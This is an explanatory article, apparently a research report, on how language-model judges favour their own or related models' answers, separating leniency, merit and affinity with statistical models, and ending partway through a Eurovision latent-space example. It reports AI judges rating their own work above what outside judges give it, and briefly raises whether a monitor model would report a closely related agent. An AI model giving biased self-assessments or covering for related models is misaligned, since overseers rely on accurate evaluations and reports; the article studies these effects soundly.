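# Separating affinity from merit when AI models judge one another: latent space models of who rates whom

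## When the contestants are also the judges

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do much of the grading of other language models. In this method, called "LLM-as-a-judge", a researcher gives one model a question and a second model's answer, and asks for a score. This is fast and cheap, but only a few companies make the strongest models, so the models good enough to grade are often the ones being tested, or are closely related to them. A high score may then come from a good answer, from a judge that gives everyone high scores, or from some fit between that judge and that answer. Statisticians have faced the same problem with people who rate one another, most studied in the Eurovision Song Contest, and have built models of who rates whom to separate these causes.

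### One high mark, three explanations

Suppose four models, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, answer the same questions, and each then marks all four sets of answers, including its own, out of ten. A model is a judge when it gives a mark and a candidate when it receives one. The marks in this example are invented.

| Judge | Ash's answers | Birch's answers | Cedar's answers | Elm's answers | Average given |
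|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Birch | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cedar | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Elm | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Average received | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The highest mark is the 9 that Ash gives Birch. Part of it may be leniency, a judge's tendency to rate everyone high or low: Ash's marks average 7, while the whole table averages 6. Part may be merit, the quality of a candidate's work whoever judges it, since Birch's marks from the four judges also average 7. A lenient judge and a good candidate together account for 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. The last point belongs to the pair. Ash gives Birch more than Ash's general generosity and Birch's general standing would predict, and the name for that extra support is affinity. In full:

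rating = overall average + judge's leniency + candidate's merit + affinity of this judge for this candidate

9 = 6 + 1 + 1 + 1

The same subtraction works on every cell. Elm is the strictest judge and the weakest candidate, so the first three terms predict that it will give itself a 4. It gives itself a 5, which is a low score but one point above the prediction, so Elm shows as much affinity for its own work as Ash does.

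Skipping part of the subtraction gives misleading results. Birch gives itself 8 and the others 7, 5 and 4. Ash gives itself 8 and receives 7, 5 and 4 from the others. The two gaps are identical, but Birch's comes partly from merit and Ash's partly from leniency. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found both mistakes in earlier research on language models. Some studies compared a judge's marks for its own work with its marks for other work, so the gap included differences in merit. Others compared a judge's marks for its own work with an independent judge's marks for the same work, so the gap included differences in leniency.

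The leftovers in the invented table are +1 where Ash and Birch rate themselves or each other, +1 where Cedar and Elm do the same, and −1 everywhere else. They are relative, and by construction they sum to zero across each row and down each column. We therefore can't tell from the sixteen numbers whether Ash and Birch mark each other up or mark Cedar and Elm down.

Tables like this exist for real models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line, answer 620 clinical questions submitted by practising US physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. As Ansari and colleagues point out,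 this rate depends on both the quality of the judge's answer and the judge's behaviour. The panel as a whole put Claude Opus 5 first in 69.3% of its rankings and Qwen 3.8 27B last on average, so the two rates alone don't show that the first model favours itself and the second does not.

### How a language model gives a verdict

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes three forms of judging. In the pointwise form the judge scores one answer, in the pairwise form it picks the better of two, and in the listwise form it ranks a whole set. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of the practice, that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Pointwise scores avoid that problem, but they may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise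 choices when the judge model changes.

The case for using such judges depends on their agreement with people. In the same study, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and it was far cheaper. But it was a poor judge of some tasks it could do itself. On ten mathematics questions, each presented with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When Zheng and colleagues gave it a reference solution, it failed in 3 of 20.

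### Where the verdicts go

Developers and researchers use these judgments to rank models, select training data and make development decisions, according to *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026).

Leaderboards are the most visible use of AI judges. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Briefcase, in which models carry out office work from simulated business projects lasting several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* names Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judges that compare the quality of the results. The company uses judges from three developers to reduce bias toward work from the same model or family, and draws one judge for each comparison. This spreads any affinity across developers but does not measure it, because the other two judges never see that pair. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark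 that has models translate a text into another language and back, also draws its three judges from developers whose models it ranks, and all three judges are themselves contestants. Each judge scores every response, so their scores can be compared, and the extra credit that a judge gave its own exact model averaged only 0.035 points.

A biased verdict has more lasting effects in training, because it helps shape the next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes a procedure for tasks whose answers a simple program can't check. The model being trained both writes the answers and scores them against a rubric, and training improves both skills. A uniform bonus for everything the model writes should do little harm here, because the training method compares the model's answers to the same question with one another, so the bonus cancels. But a preference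 for a particular habit in its own writing would not cancel, and could grow.

Monitoring is a third use. OpenAI has used one of its strongest models to read the work of its internal coding agents and flag misbehaviour. Ranking matters less here than whether a model would report another that closely resembles it.

### Kinds of kinship

Self-preference is a judge's affinity for its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses "self" in a purely empirical sense, to mean that the same underlying model wrote the text and judged it. In this sense, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

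The first reports of models favouring their own output date from 2023. That year Zheng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher, but they considered their data too limited to establish a bias. A year later Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured their own summaries of news articles, though the comparison did not control for the quality of each summary.

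Family preference is a judge's affinity for answers by other models from the same developer's line. Awuni and colleagues designed their panel so that no judge sees its own answers, which separates family preference from self-preference. Many other panels mix the two. In the clinical study, for example, a family average for the two Claude models includes each judge's marks for itself.

A developer's name is also a rough guide to which models are related. Lineage is broader, since models can share an origin through common training data, a common base model or training on one another's outputs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) separates two of these routes in its evaluation of an AI coach for dental hygiene. Its designers classed Qwen3.8-27B and Granite-4.2-30B as relatives of the coach through the models they had built it on, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a relative through the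 training data. The name of the company behind the coach would not have revealed any of these ties. Gemma-4-31B, related by neither route, served as the neutral control.

A bloc is a group of judges that rate one another's work higher than outsiders do, for whatever reason. In the invented table, Ash and Birch form one bloc, and Cedar and Elm form another. Collusion is bloc rating that depends on an understanding between the judges. Bloc rating can also come from shared taste, which can account for much of it without any such understanding. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* described a simple way this could happen. When one model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and a second model marks the answer, the marker in effect answers the question too and checks whether the two answers match. Two copies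 of one model will match more often than two different models, so the copy gets the better mark, even if the marker doesn't recognize it and the two have no understanding. The same would happen if one person answered the question at one sitting and marked it at another.

### From choices to numbers

Pairwise judging produces wins and losses where the table above has marks. The standard way to turn them into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each candidate a single number, its ability, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two abilities. If Birch's ability is 1.5 and Cedar's is 0.5, then

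P(Birch beats Cedar) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.5 − 0.5)) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73

These abilities are on the logit scale, which replaces a probability p with ln(p / (1 − p)). An even chance is zero, and a lead of one logit means winning 73% of the time. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a statistician can add effects such as merit and affinity without ever predicting a probability above 100%.

The formula is also used outside leaderboards. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) describes a critic, a model that scores a search agent's possible next steps. The critic's training uses the same function of a difference in scores. The agent proposes ten steps and takes the one the critic scores highest. The critic and the agent come from the same model family.

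Pairwise choice removes the effect of a judge's leniency, because a judge that must pick one of two answers cannot be generous to both. That leaves only merit and affinity to separate. A strict ranking has the same effect. The plain Bradley–Terry model has no term for the judge, so a win counts the same whoever awarded it. Artificial Analysis fits a variant called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges by adding a term for the quality of the judging. But it has no term for one judge's affinity for one candidate, so a steady affinity would shift the candidate's rating in proportion to how often that judge is used.

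### Why one round is not enough

A round is one complete set of ratings among the same participants, such as one prompt that every model answers and every model judges, or one year's song contest. Statisticians also call it a replicate. The clinical study contains 620 rounds, each an eight-by-eight table.

Within a single round, affinity and accident look the same. Ash's extra point for Birch might be a steady tendency, or it might come from the order in which Ash read the answers. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries in a pair, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues assembled, 55.4% of the verdicts also changed with the order.

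Shuffling the order in each round turns this into random error. Averaging over 620 independent rounds reduces that error to about a twenty-fifth of its size in one round but leaves a steady affinity unchanged. This is why the models of rating networks need the same participants to meet repeatedly.

In the clinical study, each model wrote one answer per question, and each family had two models. Ansari and colleagues say that separating a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for its family's would require more models per family and repeated answers from each model. More questions of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not separate the two preferences.

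Mutual ratings can provide some evidence of affinity even without an outside measure of merit. Suppose GPT-4 and Llama 2 each compare their own summary with the other's, and each model's preference for its own is scored between 0 and 1. If both judged by the same view of merit, the two scores would add up to exactly 1, however unequal the summaries were. Panickssery and colleagues found that the sum exceeded 1 for every pair of models they tested, so at least one judge in each pair favored its own work. The sum is not enough to tell which one did, or by how much.

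Merit is a harder case. Suppose that all four judges in the invented table overrate long answers, and that Birch writes the longest. Birch's marks average 7, but they would look the same if its answers were actually better, and a thousand more rounds would only confirm the average. Statisticians call a quantity identified when enough data of the given kind would determine it without extra assumptions. A reference score is a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as human ratings or a checkable correct answer. Which quantities can a table of mutual ratings identify by itself, and which require a reference score?

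## Comparing different judges on the same answer

The subtraction used on the invented table has a standard form. Write P(j,c) for the rating that judge j gives candidate c. Then

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

where μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's leniency, b_c is the candidate's merit, and γ_jc (gamma) is this judge's affinity for this candidate. As it stands, the equation has more unknowns than the table has cells, so many different combinations would fit. By convention, statisticians make the leniencies sum to zero, the merits sum to zero, and the affinities sum to zero along every row and down every column. Only one solution is then left:

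γ_jc = P(j,c) − average of row j − average of column c + μ

Removing the row and column averages in this way is called double-centring. It produced the leftovers of +1 and −1 from the invented table.

Psychologists use the same decomposition, called the social relations model, for groups of people who rate one another. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) describe it in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, where leniency is the "perceiver effect", merit the "target effect" and affinity the "relationship effect". They note that a single rating per pair isn't enough to distinguish the relationship effect from measurement error, a problem that repeated rounds address. In their design people don't rate themselves, so the diagonal of the table is blank. In a panel of language models the diagonal is usually filled, and self-preference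 would show there.

### Along the row or down the column

Few studies of self-preference double-centre the whole table. Most compare a judge's rating of its own work with one other average. This can be the average rating the judge gives to other models' work (the row contrast) or the average rating other judges give to the same work (the column contrast).

Take n models that all judge one another and themselves. The ratings in row j add up to n(μ + a_j), because the merits and affinities cancel in the sum. Remove the judge's own cell, average the n − 1 cells that are left, and subtract:

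row contrast = n/(n − 1) × (b_j + γ_jj)

The same steps down the column give

column contrast = n/(n − 1) × (a_j + γ_jj)

The row contrast therefore removes leniency and keeps merit, and the column contrast does the reverse. The factor n/(n − 1) appears because the comparison average leaves out the judge's own rating.

In the invented table all four models have exactly the same affinity for themselves, one point, yet neither contrast gives all four the same value:

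| Model | Leniency | Merit | Affinity for itself | Row contrast | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Birch | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Cedar | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Elm | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Elm, a strict judge and a weak candidate, appears unbiased on both contrasts. The two are free of distortion only for Cedar, which is average as a judge and as a candidate.

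The column contrast needs no further correction in the common case where every row has the same total. No judge can then be more lenient than another, so a_j is zero and the column contrast equals n/(n − 1) × γ_jj. Strict rankings and balanced pairwise comparisons both produce equal row totals.

### What the row contrast does to real panels

Awuni and colleagues built a panel of four open-weight model families to run both contrasts: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from these families answered 194 prompts from three public collections. A judge from each family then compared the answers from all six pairs of families on every prompt, in both orders, which makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. They scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged the scores over the two orders.

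The row contrast mostly measured how good each family's answers were. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with Bradley–Terry ability. It made Qwen, the strongest candidate, look strongly biased toward its own family (0.160) and Yi, the weakest, look neutral (−0.004).

Unlike the row contrast, the column contrast was the same for Qwen and Yi, at 0.076. Qwen's answers received 0.620 of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 from the other three judges, while Yi's received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. The contrast was 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama, and the average over all four models was 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). The correlation between the contrast and ability fell to −0.24. Qwen's strength had added about 0.084 to its row contrast, and Yi's weakness had subtracted about 0.080 from Yi's, which was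 enough to hide Yi's self-preference completely.

The same error can make a model appear to prefer its own work when it doesn't. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, then rate their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no prose, so writing style could not influence the ratings. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the other models' selections 3.79, the largest gap of the ten. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

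When Chae and colleagues fitted a model with terms for each judge's severity and each selector's quality, the average self-preference across the ten judges was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 after they dropped two judges that gave almost every selection one of two neighbouring scores. The average was also not significant when they kept all ten judges but let the effect differ between them. The effect varied a good deal between judges in that version, so an average near zero may still include some judges that favour their own selections and some that mark them down.

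### Whether quality explains the family lift

The column contrast removes merit only to the extent that the panel agrees on it, so Awuni and colleagues checked whether better answers still explained the lift. They fitted a series of regressions predicting the support an answer received, adding controls for ability, similarity of style, length, and the identity of judge, candidate and opponent. Across the series, the coefficient for sharing a family rose from 0.270 to 0.301 on the logit scale, which corresponds to odds ratios of 1.31 and 1.35.

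Three researchers in language processing also labelled 400 of the comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers. The team excluded one of them, under criteria set beforehand, for labels that looked careless. The other two agreed on 266 items, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. Adding the human label on those 248 changed the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

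These checks are weaker evidence than they look. In a fully crossed design, every answer has exactly one judge from its own family and three from other families, whatever its quality. A measure of quality that is the same for all four judges is therefore unrelated to whether judge and candidate share a family, so adding it should barely change the coefficient. (A small rise is normal in logistic models when a useful predictor is added.) The design already controls for merit that all the judges see alike, but neither it nor the human label controls for merit that mainly the related judge can see. A Qwen judge might follow a Qwen answer's reasoning better than the other judges do, and be right to give it more credit.

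Controlling for how predictable each judge found each answer, which varies from judge to judge, did make a difference. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability using the probability the judge assigned to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the first 400 characters. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. Adding this measure cut the family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%, and the remainder was still statistically significant. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Coefficients in such models can shift for technical reasons, and some common cause could make an answer both easier to predict and better liked.

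The direction of the result held in most of the checks. Running the smaller judges at full numerical precision, instead of the compressed versions used in the main experiment, gave 0.066. A set of prompts held back for confirmation gave 0.062. Across 72 ways of doing the analysis, the estimate was always positive but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, so its size depends heavily on analytic choices. It also depends on which models are judges, and the average lift falls to 0.037 without Qwen. All four model families date from 2024, and the prompts were open-ended English requests, with no code or mathematics that could be checked.

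### Verdicts that follow the order

More than half of the panel's verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues showed that this was more than random noise. If a judge has a settled preference between two answers and reports it correctly with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma and Yi judges exceeded that limit, reversing themselves on 78.8% and 53.4% of pairs. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, its verdicts conflict whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². For Gemma, that gives a q of about 0.88. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) stayed under 50%, so their reversals could come from random noise or position bias.

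Showing each pair in both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for family preference, because a pair counts as a tie if the judge's verdict changes with the order. But this also discards any real family preference on those pairs. Among pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the average lift was 21.1 points, about three times the headline figure of 6.7. The higher figure isn't a corrected estimate, because the more consistent judges, especially Qwen, supply more of those pairs. The 6.7 points seems to describe how much family preference shifted this panel's results, and it may understate how strongly the judges prefer models from their own family when they attend to content.

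A panel in which one judge shares a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four families. Not all of this is due to family preference. A panel consisting only of Gemma changed 58.3% of outcomes, and most of that must come from Gemma's bias toward the answer in the first position. The 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, although win rates there are a different quantity.

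### Leniency in the column: the case of GPT-5.6 Terra

Ansari and colleagues used newer models and collected both scores and rankings of the same clinical answers, so we can see how leniency affects the column contrast. Judges scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and could rank the answers in a different order from their scores.

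Both main measures are column contrasts. Answer Rank Bias is the average rank the seven outside judges give an answer minus the rank its author gives it. Answer Score Bias is the author's average score for the answer minus the outside judges' average score. For both measures, a positive value means that the author rates its own answer more favorably than the outside judges do.

| Judge | Mean rank of its answers | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own answer beats a rival |
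|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

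Across all judges and questions, Ansari and colleagues found an average rank bias of +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). By this measure, all eight judges favoured their own answers. This includes the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last and whose low win rates would have suggested no bias.

GPT-5.6 Terra has the second-largest rank bias and the most negative score bias. From the published averages, it gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5, while the outside judges gave them about 4.4 (author's own calculation). The scores alone suggest that Terra underrates itself, yet it ranked those same answers above 93.7% of competing answers. The natural explanation is that Terra is strict with every model, but less strict with itself than with its rivals. In the notation above, its a_j is a large negative number that outweighs a positive γ_jj. Strictness applied equally to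 all answers doesn't change their order, so the affinity is visible in the ranking.

The opposite mistake is probably more common, because lenient judges look as if they favour their relatives. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) had three models judge how 25 models, including the judges themselves, handled conversations with people in a suicidal crisis, using yes-or-no criteria that clinicians had approved. The top-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, came from Meta, and so did the most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick. This could look like favouritism. *DistressBench* then fitted leniency and merit to the 3 × 25 table of scores. Maverick's leniency was +0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the residual for its own answers was slightly negative, at −0.009.

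They also removed each model's related judge from the panel, a test that leniency could again have made misleading. Removing any judge lowered scores, because the remaining two had to agree before a criterion counted as met, and removing Maverick, the lenient judge, lowered them most. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, is related to Maverick and lost 0.069 when it was removed. Models unrelated to any judge lost 0.076 from the same change, so Muse Spark 1.2 had gained nothing from the relationship. If its loss had been compared with the average over all three possible removals, 0.053, the relationship would have appeared to account for 0.016 of its score.

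### What 1.22 places amounts to

Ranks solve the leniency problem but bring two complications. A judge giving scores can raise its own mark without changing the others, but a judge ranking answers must push others down to move its own up. When all eight judges do this, each answer gains from its own author's ranking and loses a little from the other seven.

Suppose that judges lift their own answers by s places on average. Each lift pushes the other seven answers down by s places in total, or s/7 each. The gap between an author's placing and the outside placing is then s + s/7, or 8s/7. If that gap is 1.22, s is 1.22 × 7/8, or about 1.07 places. This is this report's own calculation, and Ansari and colleagues report only the 1.22. Their figure correctly describes the gap between inside and outside judges, but about an eighth of it comes from the outside judges promoting their own answers.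 Pairwise support is shared out in the same way, so the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues measured among four families correspond to a lift of about 5.0 points (6.7 × 3/4).

Rank bias is also limited because a judge can't place its own answers higher than first. Outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.01 on average, so the largest rank bias it could have shown was about 1.01, and it showed 0.97 (author's calculation from the published averages). GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the outside judges ranked at about 4.67, could have shown a bias more than three times as large. Ansari and colleagues take the order of the eight judges as a sign that self-preference depends on the individual judge rather than on the quality of its answers. The Qwen results support this interpretation, since those judges could have shown a large bias but showed little. For Opus, we can't tell from the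 ranking whether the preference is mild or very strong.

### Relatives, names and longer conversations

Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. In half of the ratings behind this figure, judges were rating their own answers.

The two averages together give some information about how judges rate siblings. If a judge treated its sibling's answers exactly as an outsider would, the family average should be about half of 1.22, or 0.61. It is twice that. Judges place a sibling's answers roughly 1.16 places higher than judges from other families do, compared with roughly 1.39 for their own answers (author's own calculation, assuming that both averages weight questions and models equally). So most of what looks like self-preference in this panel appears to extend to the sibling. The remaining difference could be a special liking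 for the judge's own text, but with only one sibling per judge, it could equally be a mild dislike of that sibling's answers.

A judge might also recognise a relative by name. For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the judging and told the judges which model wrote each answer. Rank bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 (change −0.094, 95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040). It fell for seven of the eight judges, though after correction for multiple tests only the fall for Claude Opus 5 was statistically significant. Names therefore weren't producing the bias, and hiding them, as many benchmarks do to guard against it, removes very little of it.

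Labels can still affect scores in other conditions. In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges one selection at a time and described it, sometimes falsely, as either the judge's own or another language model's. The selections came in pairs that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Across the four criteria, selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on the seven-point scale than those labeled as another model's, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges. The selection's true source had no detectable effect.

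The difference between the two experiments may come from what the judges were told. Chae and colleagues told each judge outright which work was its own. In the clinical study, each judge saw eight product names and had to identify its own, which models can't always do. The clinical judges also ranked eight full answers at once, so they had much more information than a label. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

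The scoring criteria don't seem to explain the clinical result either. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, without any criteria, the bias was 1.26 places. The bias also didn't clearly depend on the medical subject. Its average ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that chance could explain.

The second half of the study replaced single answers with consultations. Each of the eight models played the physician in 200 teaching cases, with a Mistral model from outside the panel playing the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Rank bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, smaller than for single answers, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

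Qwen 3.5 122B shows why the column contrast is useful. Its conversations were ranked best at two turns and worst at eight, and the share of rivals it ranked below itself fell accordingly, from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias fell only from 0.62 to 0.41, so it still rated its own conversations more highly than the outside judges did, even as their opinion of its work fell sharply.

Two gaps limit all of these results. Each model answered and judged each question only once, so it is unknown how much the results would change on a second run. A blinded review by physicians was also unfinished when the paper appeared. Without that review, the study shows that judges disagree with the panel about their own answers, but not that the judges are wrong. If one model has information about a recent drug trial that seven other judges lack, it may both cite the trial in its answer and give credit for citing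 it, while the others do neither. That model would show a positive rank bias even though its judgment was correct.

### Panels where little or nothing turns up

The column contrast doesn't always find self-preference, as in *DistressBench* and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). The latter is a benchmark that plants errors in real scientific papers and checks whether AI reviewers catch them. Three models from different developers judge whether each review found each error. For eight reviewing systems that each run on a single developer's models, the judge from the same family credited fewer detections than the other two judges did, by an average of 1.37 percentage points on astrophysics papers and 0.17 on machine-learning papers. Adjusting for how readily each judge said "detected" in general barely changed these averages.

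The adjustment mattered more for single systems. The OpenAI judge was the most generous of the three overall. On the machine-learning papers, it gave one GPT-5.5 reviewer 1.94 points more than the other judges did, but this was 0.73 points less than expected given its usual generosity, so the gap is not a sign of favouritism.

Other panels do show the effect. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. They measured how much more each judge favoured its own or a related model than the annotators did, then subtracted the same excess for unrelated control judges. The result was positive for nine of the twelve combinations, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 points. (If both excesses cover the same pairs, the human labels cancel, leaving a column contrast.) A shared family name was a poor predictor of the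 exceptions. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

These studies probably disagree in part because they asked different types of question, and a narrow question seems to leave less room for affinity. The peer-review judges checked a review against a written record of the planted error, and any two of them agreed almost perfectly. In *DistressBench*, each criterion named a single behaviour. In the multilingual study, the effect averaged 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for naturalness and only 1.7 for safety, although the annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, so the judges had little to distort. The clinical study is a partial counterexample because its five criteria did not reduce the bias, but "clinical utility" on a scale of 0 to 5 is still a broad question.

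A null result can also occur because the method cannot detect a bias. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* notes that the column contrast compares judges with one another, so it would miss a preference shared by all three, such as a taste for a certain style of review. Small panels can also miss small effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the one model that judged its own summaries scored them within 1.5 points of what the other three judges gave them, usually slightly lower. The paper limits this null result to its own setting because the design could detect only effects about as large as the ordinary disagreement between its judges.

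That ordinary disagreement was large. GPT-4o-mini rated the summaries by Qwen3-235B 13.4 to 15.5 points above the panel's consensus, while GPT-OSS-120b, another OpenAI model, rated them 10.2 to 14.7 points below it. Neither judge was rating its own work or a relative's, so a contrast built around the diagonal would have missed these disagreements. A panel of eight has eight diagonal cells and 56 others, and the affinities in those 56 may have their own pattern.

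## Placing judges in a latent space: eighteen Eurovision contests

A panel of eight language models has 56 affinities between different models, and a song contest with 49 countries has 2,352. A latent space model summarises these affinities by giving each participant a point on a map, called its latent position, and placing the points so that judges tend to support nearby candidates. With two coordinates per country, 98 numbers replace the 2,352 affinities. The Eurovision Song Contest suits this approach because the competing countries vote for one another and many return every year.

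### A map of who names whom

Hoff, Raftery and Handcock (2002), in *Latent Space Approaches to Social Network Analysis*, introduced the model for groups in which each member either names or does not name each of the others, for example as a friend. Network researchers call such a link a tie. In the simplest version, the chance of a tie from i to j depends on the distance between their points:

logit p_ij = α − |z_i − z_j|

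Here z_i and z_j are the two points, |z_i − z_j| is the straight-line distance between them, and the logit is the scale the Bradley–Terry model uses. The intercept α is the log-odds of a tie between two members at the same point, and each unit of distance lowers the log-odds by one. The model can also include known facts about a pair, such as whether two pupils are of the same sex, as extra terms.

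The model assumes that ties are independent once the members' positions are given. If we know where Ash, Birch and Cedar are, knowing that Ash supports Birch doesn't help us predict whether Birch supports Cedar. Any tendency for ties to cluster must therefore come from the positions. They can produce clusters because if Ash is near Birch and Birch is near Cedar, then Ash and Cedar can't be far apart. Friends of friends therefore tend to be friends, and members also tend to return ties.

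One test case was a monastery where 18 monks had reported which of the others they had positive relations with. Their answers contained 49 closed chains, in which one monk named a second, the second named a third, and the first also named the third. When Hoff and colleagues randomly reassigned the ties 500 times, keeping the number of others each monk named, they never found more than 35 such chains. A two-dimensional map fitted the answers better than an earlier model that took the monks' factions as given, with a log-likelihood of −66.02 against −82.12 (closer to zero is better) and 34 parameters instead of 37. The map also separated the factions without any information about them and placed one monk between two groups.

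The distance from i to j is the same as the distance from j to i, so the model gives both directions the same chance. In 26 of the 153 pairs of monks, only one of the two named the other. For such a pair, a distance model can do no better than a 50% chance each way, however many dimensions the map has. A map of judges has the same restriction, so Ash's affinity for Birch has to equal Birch's affinity for Ash.

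### Eurovision's voting blocs

D'Angelo, Murphy and Alfò (2019), in *Latent space modelling of multidimensional networks*, extended the model to repeated rounds and applied it to the Eurovision contests from 1998 to 2015. Other researchers had been looking for voting blocs since the 1990s, according to the study's preprint (D'Angelo, Murphy and Alfò, 2018). Yair (1995) sorted 22 countries into Mediterranean, Western and Northern blocs from their votes between 1975 and 1992, though without much statistical testing. Fenn and colleagues (2006) found groups in the contests of 1992 to 2003 that geography only partly explained. Ginsburgh and Noury (2008) argued that countries with similar cultures may favour one another. Studies found that geography, culture and migration had some influence on the votes, but none of these factors fully explained them.

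D'Angelo and colleagues used the votes, rather than any of these explanations, to estimate which countries were close, and then compared the result with geography.

The data cover the eighteen contests from 1998, when all the competing countries introduced voting by the public, to 2015, the year before a rule change allowed a country to support up to 20 songs. Forty-nine countries took part at least once. In each contest, a country gave points to exactly ten others, from 12 for its favourite down to 1, and could not vote for itself. A tie from i to j in a given year means that country i put country j in its top ten, so 12 points count the same as one.

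Every country casts the same number of votes, so no country can be more lenient than another, just as with a strict ranking. The fixed number also conflicts slightly with the assumption of independence, because a country that votes for one song has only nine votes left for the rest. D'Angelo and colleagues justify ignoring the order of the ten votes by citing a theorem about drawing a few items from a large population, which they take to be the 48 other countries. But a final has far fewer than 48 songs, so ten is a large share of them.

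### One set of positions, one weight per contest

With k standing for the year, the model is

logit p_ij(k) = α(k) − β(k) d_ij

where i is the judge, j is the candidate and d_ij is the squared distance between them. Squaring penalises distant pairs more heavily, since a pair twice as far apart has four times the d.

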